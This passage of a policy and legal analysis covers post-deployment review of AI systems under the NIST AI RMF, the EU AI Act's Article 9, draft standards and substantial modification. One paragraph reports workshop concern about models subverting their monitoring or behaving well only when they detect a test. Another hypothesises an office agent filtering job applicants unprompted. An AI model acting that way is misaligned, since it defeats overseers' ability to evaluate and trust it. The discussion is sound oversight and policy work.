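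The Playbook contains most elements of the strong policy. It suggests establishing how often to review systems, separating testing from development and outlining requirements for change management. NIST also suggests defining acceptable limits for performance and what to do when a system falls outside them, but the hospital would have to set the review frequency and the limits itself.

### The generative AI profile

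A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. In July 2024, NIST released one for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It drew on a public working group that focused on four subjects: governance, content provenance (where content comes from), testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST says the profile's suggested actions mainly address these subjects.

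Incident disclosure is most closely connected to review after launch. The main framework already includes it in Manage 4.3, under which organisations tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. Disclosure can also be an event trigger for review at other organisations. If one lender reports that its chatbot invented loan terms, another lender that uses the same model can test its own chatbot before it misleads a customer. Disclosure depends on monitoring, because an organisation can only disclose failures that it notices. The profile's actions are suggestions, like those in the Playbook.

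### Revisions and additions in 2025 and 2026

In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST said it expected to hold a formal review with the AI community no later than 2028 and planned to integrate comments on the Playbook twice a year. NIST's *Playbook Audit Log* does not show these twice-yearly updates. Its latest entry is from August 2023, possibly because NIST received few useful comments or stopped updating the log.

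A White House instruction set off the current revision before the 2028 date. In the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). This could affect Govern 3.1, which calls for a diverse team to inform risk decisions throughout the lifecycle. The outcomes on review, change management and deactivation don't mention these subjects, so the instruction alone gives NIST no reason to rewrite them.

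NIST has been adding documents related to the framework. It took comments until January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. In April, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating as a security model for AI. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST opened comments in July on templates for public documentation of AI. NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards body.

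*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the most relevant addition on review timing. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among the field's open questions, along with what should trigger a re-evaluation and when re-evaluation should stop. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also repeatedly requested more guidance on monitoring methods.

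Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI and touch on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Workshop participants asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring. The question matters for every outcome that relies on measurement, because a system that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass each scheduled review. The workshops gathered expert opinion and did not measure how often organisations review their systems, but they show that many practitioners lack an agreed basis for deciding how often to review.

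### Evidence of use and legal weight

NIST released the framework without publishing evidence that it works. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (NIST, 2023) leaves evaluation to future work and encourages users to check periodically whether their risk management has improved. Adoption figures would be hard to interpret, because an organisation that follows five outcomes and one that follows all 72 can both say they use the framework.

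Companies also use the framework to organise their response to other rules. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) matches its functions to what US financial supervisors expect on validation, monitoring and fairness. The consultancy notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, though voluntary, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

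Some states have given NIST's work more direct legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's latest generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, contained a similar defence. These provisions give companies a reason to follow voluntary guidance, but also make it more important to know what counts as following it.

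### Whether an organisation can fail an outcome

Govern 1.5 has no threshold, so it is almost impossible to fail. A hospital with no review plan would fall short, but one with the five-year policy would not, because the outcome calls for a plan without setting a standard for its quality. Organisations can also choose which outcomes to pursue, so even a hospital with no plan would not breach the framework. In a state that offers a legal defence for substantial compliance, a company could argue that its weak policy qualifies. A court might disagree, but the wording of Govern 1.5 would give it little support.

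NIST replies that it designed the framework to be flexible. It considers acceptable risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". For example, a daily check that suits a sepsis model would be wasteful for software that sorts holiday photos. NIST also expects organisations to follow existing rules for their sector, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. The workshop findings partly support this reply, because if experts could not agree on the right frequency in 2025, any frequency NIST had chosen in 2023 would have been largely arbitrary.

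However, the same uncertainty makes it harder for a small organisation to choose well on its own. NIST could address this without setting universal numbers by making written limits and review dates part of the outcomes. A hospital with a 12% limit can fail to meet it, and an outsider can ask why it chose 12%. The Playbook already suggests such limits, but an organisation can ignore the suggestion and still achieve the outcome. The software industry group BSA made a related recommendation in its comments on the framework's first draft, calling for benchmarks to monitor whether organisations comply with their own governance policies.

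## The EU AI Act's risk management duty and its draft standard

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under the EU product laws listed in the Act. With some exceptions, a system is also high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement.

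The lender's model from the earlier examples is on that list because it scores people's creditworthiness. The sepsis model would probably count as a medical device in the EU, which would make it high-risk under product law. In the examples below, the lender built its own model, so it is both provider and deployer. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

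### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 requires a documented risk management system, which has to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text, which the 2026 amendments to the Act left unchanged. The process has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
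2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light in data from post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt measures that address the risks identified in step 1.

Misuse here means any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. If the lender's model is meant only to advise loan officers, busy officers who accept every recommendation without reading the file are misusing it in a foreseeable way.

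The steps leave a gap because step 4 refers back only to step 1, which covers only intended use. If the steps are read literally, the lender would have to evaluate the risk that officers stop reading files, but step 4 would not require the lender to address that risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not have this gap, because its first step covered all foreseeable risks. Another paragraph of Article 9 largely closes the gap by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce the risks found under all the steps, as far as technically feasible, through design and development.

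Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For a sepsis model, alert fatigue probably falls within this duty. The provider cannot hire more nurses for a hospital, but it can let hospitals adjust the alert threshold and warn them that a surge of very sick patients will produce more alerts.

Providers must first reduce risks through design, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the lender's model misjudges 30 of 100 applications from self-employed people. Retraining on better data cuts the errors to 15. Loan officers then check all 100 applications and catch 10 of the 15 errors, which leaves 5. The lender also tells its officers that the model is less reliable for this group. The lender could not have relied on this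 warning alone, because retraining was technically feasible.

The provider must then judge the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be acceptable. The lender might accept 5 errors among self-employed applicants and 45 among the 900 salaried ones, but it must also decide whether the total of 50 errors per 1,000 applications is acceptable. Article 9 does not define "acceptable".

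Providers must test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have already set. This prevents them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. If the lender required 90% accuracy overall and 80% for self-employed applicants, its original model would pass the first test with 92.5% and fail the second with 70%. If it could set thresholds afterwards, it might report only the overall figure. Article 9 does not set a schedule for tests after release, so later evidence comes mainly from monitoring.

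Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A company that already manages risk under another EU law, as medical device makers do, can combine the two processes.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Providers gather the data for step 3 under Article 72, which requires them to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They therefore cannot just wait for complaints. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check whether the system still complies with the Act.

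A provider can often see patterns that no single deployer would notice. If a sepsis model misses one more case a month than usual at each of 20 hospitals, each hospital might attribute this to chance. The provider would see 20 extra missed cases a month if the hospitals shared their results. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider if they have reason to think a system presents a risk, but the provider still needs a practical way to obtain the data.

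The monitoring follows a plan in the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The amendment gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation, but also leaves them to decide what makes a plan sufficient.

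Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally report to the national market surveillance authority, but some that build a system on their own general-purpose model report to the EU's AI Office instead.

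Article 73 also requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate it without delay, which includes a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose the lender learns on 1 March that its model has been using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, in breach of discrimination law. It must report this no later than 16 March and assess what went wrong. If the model's accuracy drifts from 92.5% to 85% without such a breach, there may be no serious incident, and the lender would have to find the problem through its own monitoring. Medical device makers, however, report deaths under medical device law and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

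### What the Act fixes and what it leaves open

| Subject | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk management system | Regular and systematic | The interval |
| New risk assessment | Required after a reported serious incident; monitoring data feed into the evaluation | Which other changes call for one |
| Residual risk | Acceptable for each hazard and overall | The acceptable level |
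| Testing | Before release, against metrics set beforehand | The metrics, the thresholds and any later schedule |
| Post-market monitoring | Active, systematic and planned | Which data to collect and how often to analyse them |
| Incident reports | Within 15, 10 or 2 days | When a link to the system is reasonably likely |

Reviewing a credit model every five years would be hard to defend under Article 9 if its applicants change within months. Such reviews are regular, but Article 9 also describes risk management as a continuous process and requires the provider to evaluate monitoring data. These requirements are a firmer basis for objecting to the five-year policy than anything in the NIST framework, although they don't specify whether the lender must review its model every month or every year. A substantial modification separately requires a new conformity assessment.

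### The draft standard prEN 18228

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements into detailed standards. Their draft on risk management, prEN 18228, dates from May 2026 and is 71 pages long. The free sample from CEN-CENELEC contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. Only the titles are public for the annexes and for clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements.

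The titles still reveal a good deal, because they closely follow ISO 14971, the medical device standard:

| Clause of prEN 18228 | Subject | Counterpart in ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Responsibilities, competence, acceptability criteria, plan and records | Clause 4 |
| 5 | The risk management process and the AI lifecycle | No separate clause |
| 6 and 7 | Risk analysis and risk evaluation | Clauses 5 and 6 |
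| 8 | Testing | No separate clause |
| 9 | Risk control, including the order of measures | Clause 7 |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Clause 8 |
| 11 | Risk management review | Clause 9 |
| 12 | Pre-market and post-market activities | Clause 10 |

Clause 11 of prEN 18228, on risk management review, may require a single check before release rather than recurring review. In ISO 14971, the "risk management review" is a check before release that the manufacturer has carried out its plan. Recurring review is covered separately, with top management reviewing the process at planned intervals and the manufacturer collecting and reviewing information after production. If the draft follows the same pattern, its rules on recurring review are in clause 4.2.1, on implementing and reviewing the process, and clause 12, on collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. ISO 14971 sets no fixed interval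 for either kind of recurring review, so prEN 18228 might not set one either.

Under ISO 14971, a device maker can weigh a residual risk that fails its criteria against the medical benefits, and may still release the device if the benefits are greater. No title in the draft matches this part of ISO 14971, though the draft might cover it under another heading. If it does not, the vendor of a sepsis model could not use the AI standard to argue that the lives the model saves justify a risk that exceeds the vendor's own criteria.

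The draft's definitions confirm that retirement is included. The post-market period covers installation, use, maintenance, repair, modifications and decommissioning.

#### Harm to people

The draft states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which places it in the product-safety tradition. A lender that assessed only its own lost interest income, as ISO 31000 would allow, could not use that assessment to show compliance with Article 9.

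prEN 18228 defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these. Interference counts even if it causes no loss. If the lender's system exposes an applicant's income to an employee who has no right to see it, the applicant has suffered harm under this definition even if they never find out.

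This makes the usual calculation of likelihood and severity harder. A hospital can count missed sepsis cases, but the severity of an invasion of privacy has no obvious number. The draft also distinguishes rights that the law can limit under certain conditions from absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe. For an absolute right, accepting a severe infringement because it is unlikely makes little sense. Annex C covers acceptability criteria for rights, but only its headings are public.

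#### Criteria without levels

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify acceptable levels. A provider could therefore meet the requirement with a lenient limit, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

The definitions allow an outsider to judge whether a risk is acceptable by more than a company's own preferences. Acceptable risk depends on "the current values of society", and the provider has to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing models judge 85% of self-employed applicants correctly, a lender will struggle to defend 70%. As better methods become standard, a system can also become unacceptable even though its performance has not changed. The draft appears to provide for such shifts, since the title of clause 4.4.2 refers to "establishing and updating" the criteria.

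### The role of EN 18286

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the written policies, procedures and responsibilities that keep their products in line with the Act. It includes risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. EN 18286 is the European standard for this duty. It covers the organisation that has to assess and reduce a system's risks repeatedly, and prEN 18228 covers how to do that work.

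The October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on determining the lifecycle stages, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and review. It treats quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers, so a lender's quality system could be poor even if its customers and shareholders were satisfied.

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on similar topics, did not fully match the final AI Act. The European committee therefore wrote a new standard, with an annex that maps it to ISO/IEC 42001. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, but the certificate does not create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

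### Where the standards stand

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 in July 2026. The standard gained legal effect later, when the Official Journal cited it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its entry into force to 14 October. Providers that follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity for quality management, but they must still show in another way that their risk management meets Article 9.

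The risk management standard is further behind. The draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the February 2025 due date in its catalogue entry. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027. If citation in the Official Journal then took as long as it did for EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would begin in mid-June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

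Delays have affected the whole programme. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their initial deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. As of that update, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They allowed drafts to be published directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote, and let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) presents the bodies' Technical Board decisions that autumn as support for the committee's work.

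The arguments for the shortcut are that companies need the standards before the law applies and that members settle most technical points during the enquiry anyway. However, comments can lead to substantial changes, and the national bodies would then have no final vote on them. Organisations that cannot send an expert to every meeting, such as consumer groups and small companies, also have less influence in a small drafting group. These objections matter more for harmonised standards, because following one creates a legal presumption of conformity. EN 18286 went through a formal vote despite the new option, but it remains open whether prEN 18228 will do the same.

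A related dispute concerns who can see and influence the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the Commission was not doing enough to ensure openness. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission or affect the legal status of EN 18286.

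### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 9:

- Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as the lender's credit model, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.
- Systems covered by product law, such as the sepsis model, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Official Journal of the European Union attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Since the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, the two articles have little practical effect before the new dates.

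Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore still sell it in 2030 without an Article 9 process. Drift would not end the exemption, because it changes the model's performance, not its design. The exemption may discourage improvements, since a significant redesign would make all the new requirements apply.

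Article 9 may never apply in full to some products. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws give equal or better protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. It also moves machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules.

### Whether Article 9 is precise enough to enforce

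Early legal analysis of Article 9, based on the Commission's proposal, treated the article as a backup. It would make providers find and reduce the risks that remained after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, had been applied. This reading still fits the final text and explains much of its open wording, because a list of specific risks would miss those that a backup is supposed to catch.

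Some breaches would still be easy to prove. An inspector can check whether a provider documented its process, tested the system before release and wrote down its thresholds before seeing the results. The inspector can also check whether an incident report was late, mostly by comparing dates.

Timing and acceptability are harder to judge. Suppose the lender reviews its credit model every three years, and the model's accuracy falls from 92.5% to 85% in the first two. An authority could argue that a review too late to catch such a decline is not "regular systematic review". The lender could answer that the Act sets no interval and that the review was on schedule. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

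EU product legislation often sets the aim and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, so the Act's wording can be defended as normal practice. But prEN 18228 doesn't supply that detail for acceptable risk levels, which it leaves to the provider, the company that the law is meant to control.

Written criteria would still help an authority, because a lender that falls below its own minimum accuracy has broken its own rule. If the minimum is so low that the lender still meets it, the authority has to show that the criterion itself is too weak, perhaps by comparing it with what other lenders achieve. That case is much harder to win, especially when a large fine is at stake. Article 9 is therefore likely to work well against providers that have no real process, but less well against those that carefully follow a weak one.

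## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its risk assessment current, but the provider can usually continue selling the system in the meantime. After a substantial modification, however, the Act treats the system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. A company that modifies someone else's system can also become subject to the provider's duties.

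### The definition as a test

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

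As a formula:

substantial modification = after release AND unforeseen AND (affects compliance OR alters intended purpose)

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "affects compliance". Suppose the lender from the earlier examples moves its credit model to a new operating system, reruns 10,000 old applications and gets identical results. Compliance seems unaffected, so the definition does not appear to cover the move. But the European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, includes changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* uses the same wording. A recital can guide a court's reading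 of an article but cannot override it, so the lender has a good, though not certain, argument that the move is not a substantial modification.

The definition also doesn't specify that the change must make the system worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares the definition with the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. The Blue Guide treats a changed product as new only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Under that approach, a pure improvement would not count as a substantial modification. But retraining that makes the credit model more accurate for self-employed applicants could make it less accurate for salaried ones, so a provider has to test the model on both groups before calling an update an improvement.

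### Three cases

In the clearest example in Schnurr's paper, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and its HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. The purpose has changed, the new data and feature could affect accuracy, and the vendor's assessment covered none of these changes. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification.

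A vendor recalibrates a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery. The vendor uses data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves the model's accuracy for elderly people. Unlike the change in the previous example, this update is not a substantial modification, whatever its effect on compliance. It fails the second condition because the vendor described this kind of update in advance in a change plan.

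Whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification is open to dispute. Suppose the retailer keeps using the hiring tool for its original purpose but periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. The vendor's assessment did not mention retraining. Accuracy rises from 88% to 90% for men and falls from 88% to 86% for women, but both remain above the vendor's 85% minimum for each group.

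| Condition | Hiring tool used for promotions | Hospital update under a change plan | Hiring tool retrained on new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| After release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Affects compliance | Probably | Possibly | Disputed |
| Alters intended purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Substantial modification | Yes | No | Disputed |

The retailer could argue that the tool still meets both minimums, so the change has not affected its compliance. An authority could answer that the original test results no longer describe the tool, and that the gap between men and women matters even above the minimum. The dispute is about whether a change affects compliance only when the system might now fail a requirement, or as soon as the old evidence no longer proves that it passes.

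### The new conformity assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. The work involved depends on the type of system. (The European Commission's *Article 43* still shows the text from before the July 2026 amendments.)

For credit scoring, hiring and most other uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. The lender would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial and, if so, whether the changed model complied. No one outside the lender would check either decision unless a market surveillance authority investigated.

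Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that authorities have approved to assess products. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

Systems covered by product law follow that law's procedure. AESIA reports that approving a medical device in Spain has taken about 6 to 12 months on average, and more recently up to 18. A wait that long would give the vendor of a sepsis model a strong reason to postpone improvements. However, reassessment might be quicker than a first approval, because the Blue Guide does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect.

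### Changes planned in advance

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the time of the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The lender might document that its model retrains every month on the same types of data, and that a new version is deployed only if it correctly classifies at least 90% of all applicants and 80% of self-employed applicants. A version that scores 91% and 82% stays within the plan, but one that scores 93% and 78% does not, despite its higher overall accuracy. If the lender used the second version, it would lose the exemption and probably also fail the compliance condition because it had missed its own minimum.

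Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which does not cover a model that engineers retrain by hand and release as an update. A planned update to such a model can still avoid counting as a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw, whether or not the system learns by itself. The hospital update above relies on this exclusion.

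Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines who must reassess what later. A plan that merely reserves the right to "retrain and improve the model" should not be enough, since under the recital the provider should have assessed the changes as well as announced them. The Act does not specify how much detail a plan needs. US medical device rules have a more developed version of the same idea.

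### Who becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

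The retailer that adapted its hiring tool for promotions would become the provider of the adapted version. It would need its own Article 9 process, technical documentation, monitoring plan and conformity assessment, even if it had no AI engineers. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system but would remain responsible for the versions its other customers use.

The retailer can't do this work without information from the vendor, and Article 25 obliges the vendor to cooperate. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. This list answers part of Schnurr's complaint a month earlier that the scope of the duty was unclear. Schnurr also noted that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the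 original provider, and the list does not address this gap.

A provider avoids the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption suits the maker of a general chatbot but seems of little use to the vendor of a hiring tool, because such a tool is high-risk from the start.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The article does not use the term "substantial modification", but Recital 177 treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance and also mentions changes of intended purpose.

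The test is awkward to apply to these older systems because they never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act. If the lender launched its credit model in 2026 and adds a data source in 2029, it has no such assessment in which it could have foreseen the addition. An authority might treat every later change as unforeseen, or it might accept an earlier change plan that the lender wrote for its own use. The second reading would favour companies that planned carefully before they had to, but it has less support in the definition.

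High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In earlier answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) gave the deadline as 31 December 2030, but the draft guidelines apply that date only to certain large EU databases and other IT systems.

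### Changes that require only a new risk assessment

A change can require an updated risk assessment under Article 9 without being a substantial modification. Drift is the simplest example. When a new mix of applicants lowers the accuracy of the lender's system, nobody has changed the system itself, so the drift is not "a change to an AI system" as the definition requires. Article 9 still requires the lender to evaluate the higher risk and respond. If the lender retrains the model in response, it must check that change against Article 3(23).

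The same applies to planned changes. Monthly retraining within the documented limits needs no new conformity assessment, but the results still belong in the risk management process. If accuracy for self-employed applicants fell from 85% to 81% over several months, it would still be above the lender's 80% minimum, but the lender would have good reason to find out why it fell.

A provider that used Article 3(23) as its only review trigger would therefore miss much of what Article 9 covers.

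### How the Commission reads "intended purpose"

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a deployer uses the system in a way the provider did not plan, such as when loan officers accept every recommendation, the intended purpose does not automatically change. That use may instead count as foreseeable misuse.

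Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose of a general-purpose system depends largely on how its provider describes it. If the provider's materials present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. For example, a chatbot maker could not rely on terms that ban use in hiring decisions if its advertisement shows a recruiter ranking CVs with the chatbot.

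Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released the draft on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. Companies could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

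### Hard cases

#### Settings and connected systems

Some changes alter a system's effects without changing its code. In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a hiring tool weighs criteria and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor built the settings page, so it must have expected some adjustment. But if it tested cut-off scores from 60 to 80 and the retailer chooses 40, the vendor may not have foreseen the result, and the retailer could become a provider. Vendors can reduce this risk by stating the range they tested or by blocking values outside it.

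A different difficulty arises when a change to one system affects another that uses its output. In the hospital case, a second system watches patients after surgery and sets its alert thresholds using the first system's risk scores. High scores lead to tighter thresholds, and low scores lead to looser ones to avoid unnecessary alarms. If the dividing line is 10%, a patient who would have scored 11% before the planned recalibration might score 9% after it, and the second system would then wait longer before raising an alert.

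The recalibration may well have made the score more accurate, but the ward system's vendor validated its thresholds with the old scores. The first vendor followed its plan and the second changed nothing, so neither system has undergone a substantial modification when judged separately. Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for the combined risk. Article 9 offers a partial answer, because foreseeable misuse includes behaviour that results from interaction with other AI systems. The ward system's vendor should therefore consider what happens when the system's inputs change, but it still depends on the hospital or the first vendor to tell it about the update.

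#### General-purpose systems in high-risk areas

A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general chatbot clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose listed in Annex III. It is less clear whether a company becomes one by giving all its employees the same chatbot as an office assistant. HR staff might first use it to summarise CVs and later to make tables comparing candidates' skills and degrees, while still doing the ranking themselves. Schnurr describes a similar case at a university, where teachers use a chatbot to write model answers and then grade exams by hand against them.

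The usual test is of little help here, because it compares a system with the version in its first conformity assessment, and a general chatbot never had such an assessment. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. But a high threshold would also carry risks. If the chatbot's comparison omits a candidate's main qualification, the recruiter may reject that person without opening the CV, even though a human formally made the final decision.

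Under the Commission's draft, the chatbot would already be high-risk if its maker advertised it for comparing candidates, and the maker would be the provider. If the maker had clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the company would more likely be responsible, provided that its staff's habits amounted to a change of purpose. Neither the draft's general section on intended purpose nor Article 25 explains when habits amount to such a change.

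#### Added agentic abilities

If the vendor of a high-risk hiring tool adds agentic features that the first assessment did not cover, such as planning or using other software, those features could well affect the tool's compliance. Schnurr's examples of such changes include external tools and greater autonomy.

General-purpose agents are harder to fit into the Act. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to arrange interviews for a vacancy, and the agent filters out half the applicants as one step. Filtering applicants is a high-risk use, but neither the agent's provider nor the manager chose that use. Article 25 applies when somebody modifies the intended purpose, and Schnurr argues that it does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The company could reduce the uncertainty by blocking the agent's access to applicant files, but that would make the agent less useful.

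#### A new model from the supplier

Many high-risk systems contain a general-purpose model from another company. In Schnurr's example, the vendor of the hiring tool replaces this model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor planned for it. A vendor that knows its supplier releases new models several times a year could include replacements in its first assessment, along with the tests that each new model must pass.

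The vendor's position is harder if the supplier changes the model behind an online service without warning. The definition does not require the provider to have made the change, so the hiring tool could undergo a substantial modification that its vendor notices only when accuracy falls. A strict reading of Article 25 could even make the model supplier the provider of the hiring tool, as the third party that made the modification. This would be an odd result for a supplier with thousands of customers it knows little about, and a court might well avoid it.

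A contract is the more practical solution. Article 25 already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on the information and technical access needed for compliance, and the July 2026 version expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The article does not specifically mention advance notice of updates, so vendors should ask for it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains a separate test, based on computing power, for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model.

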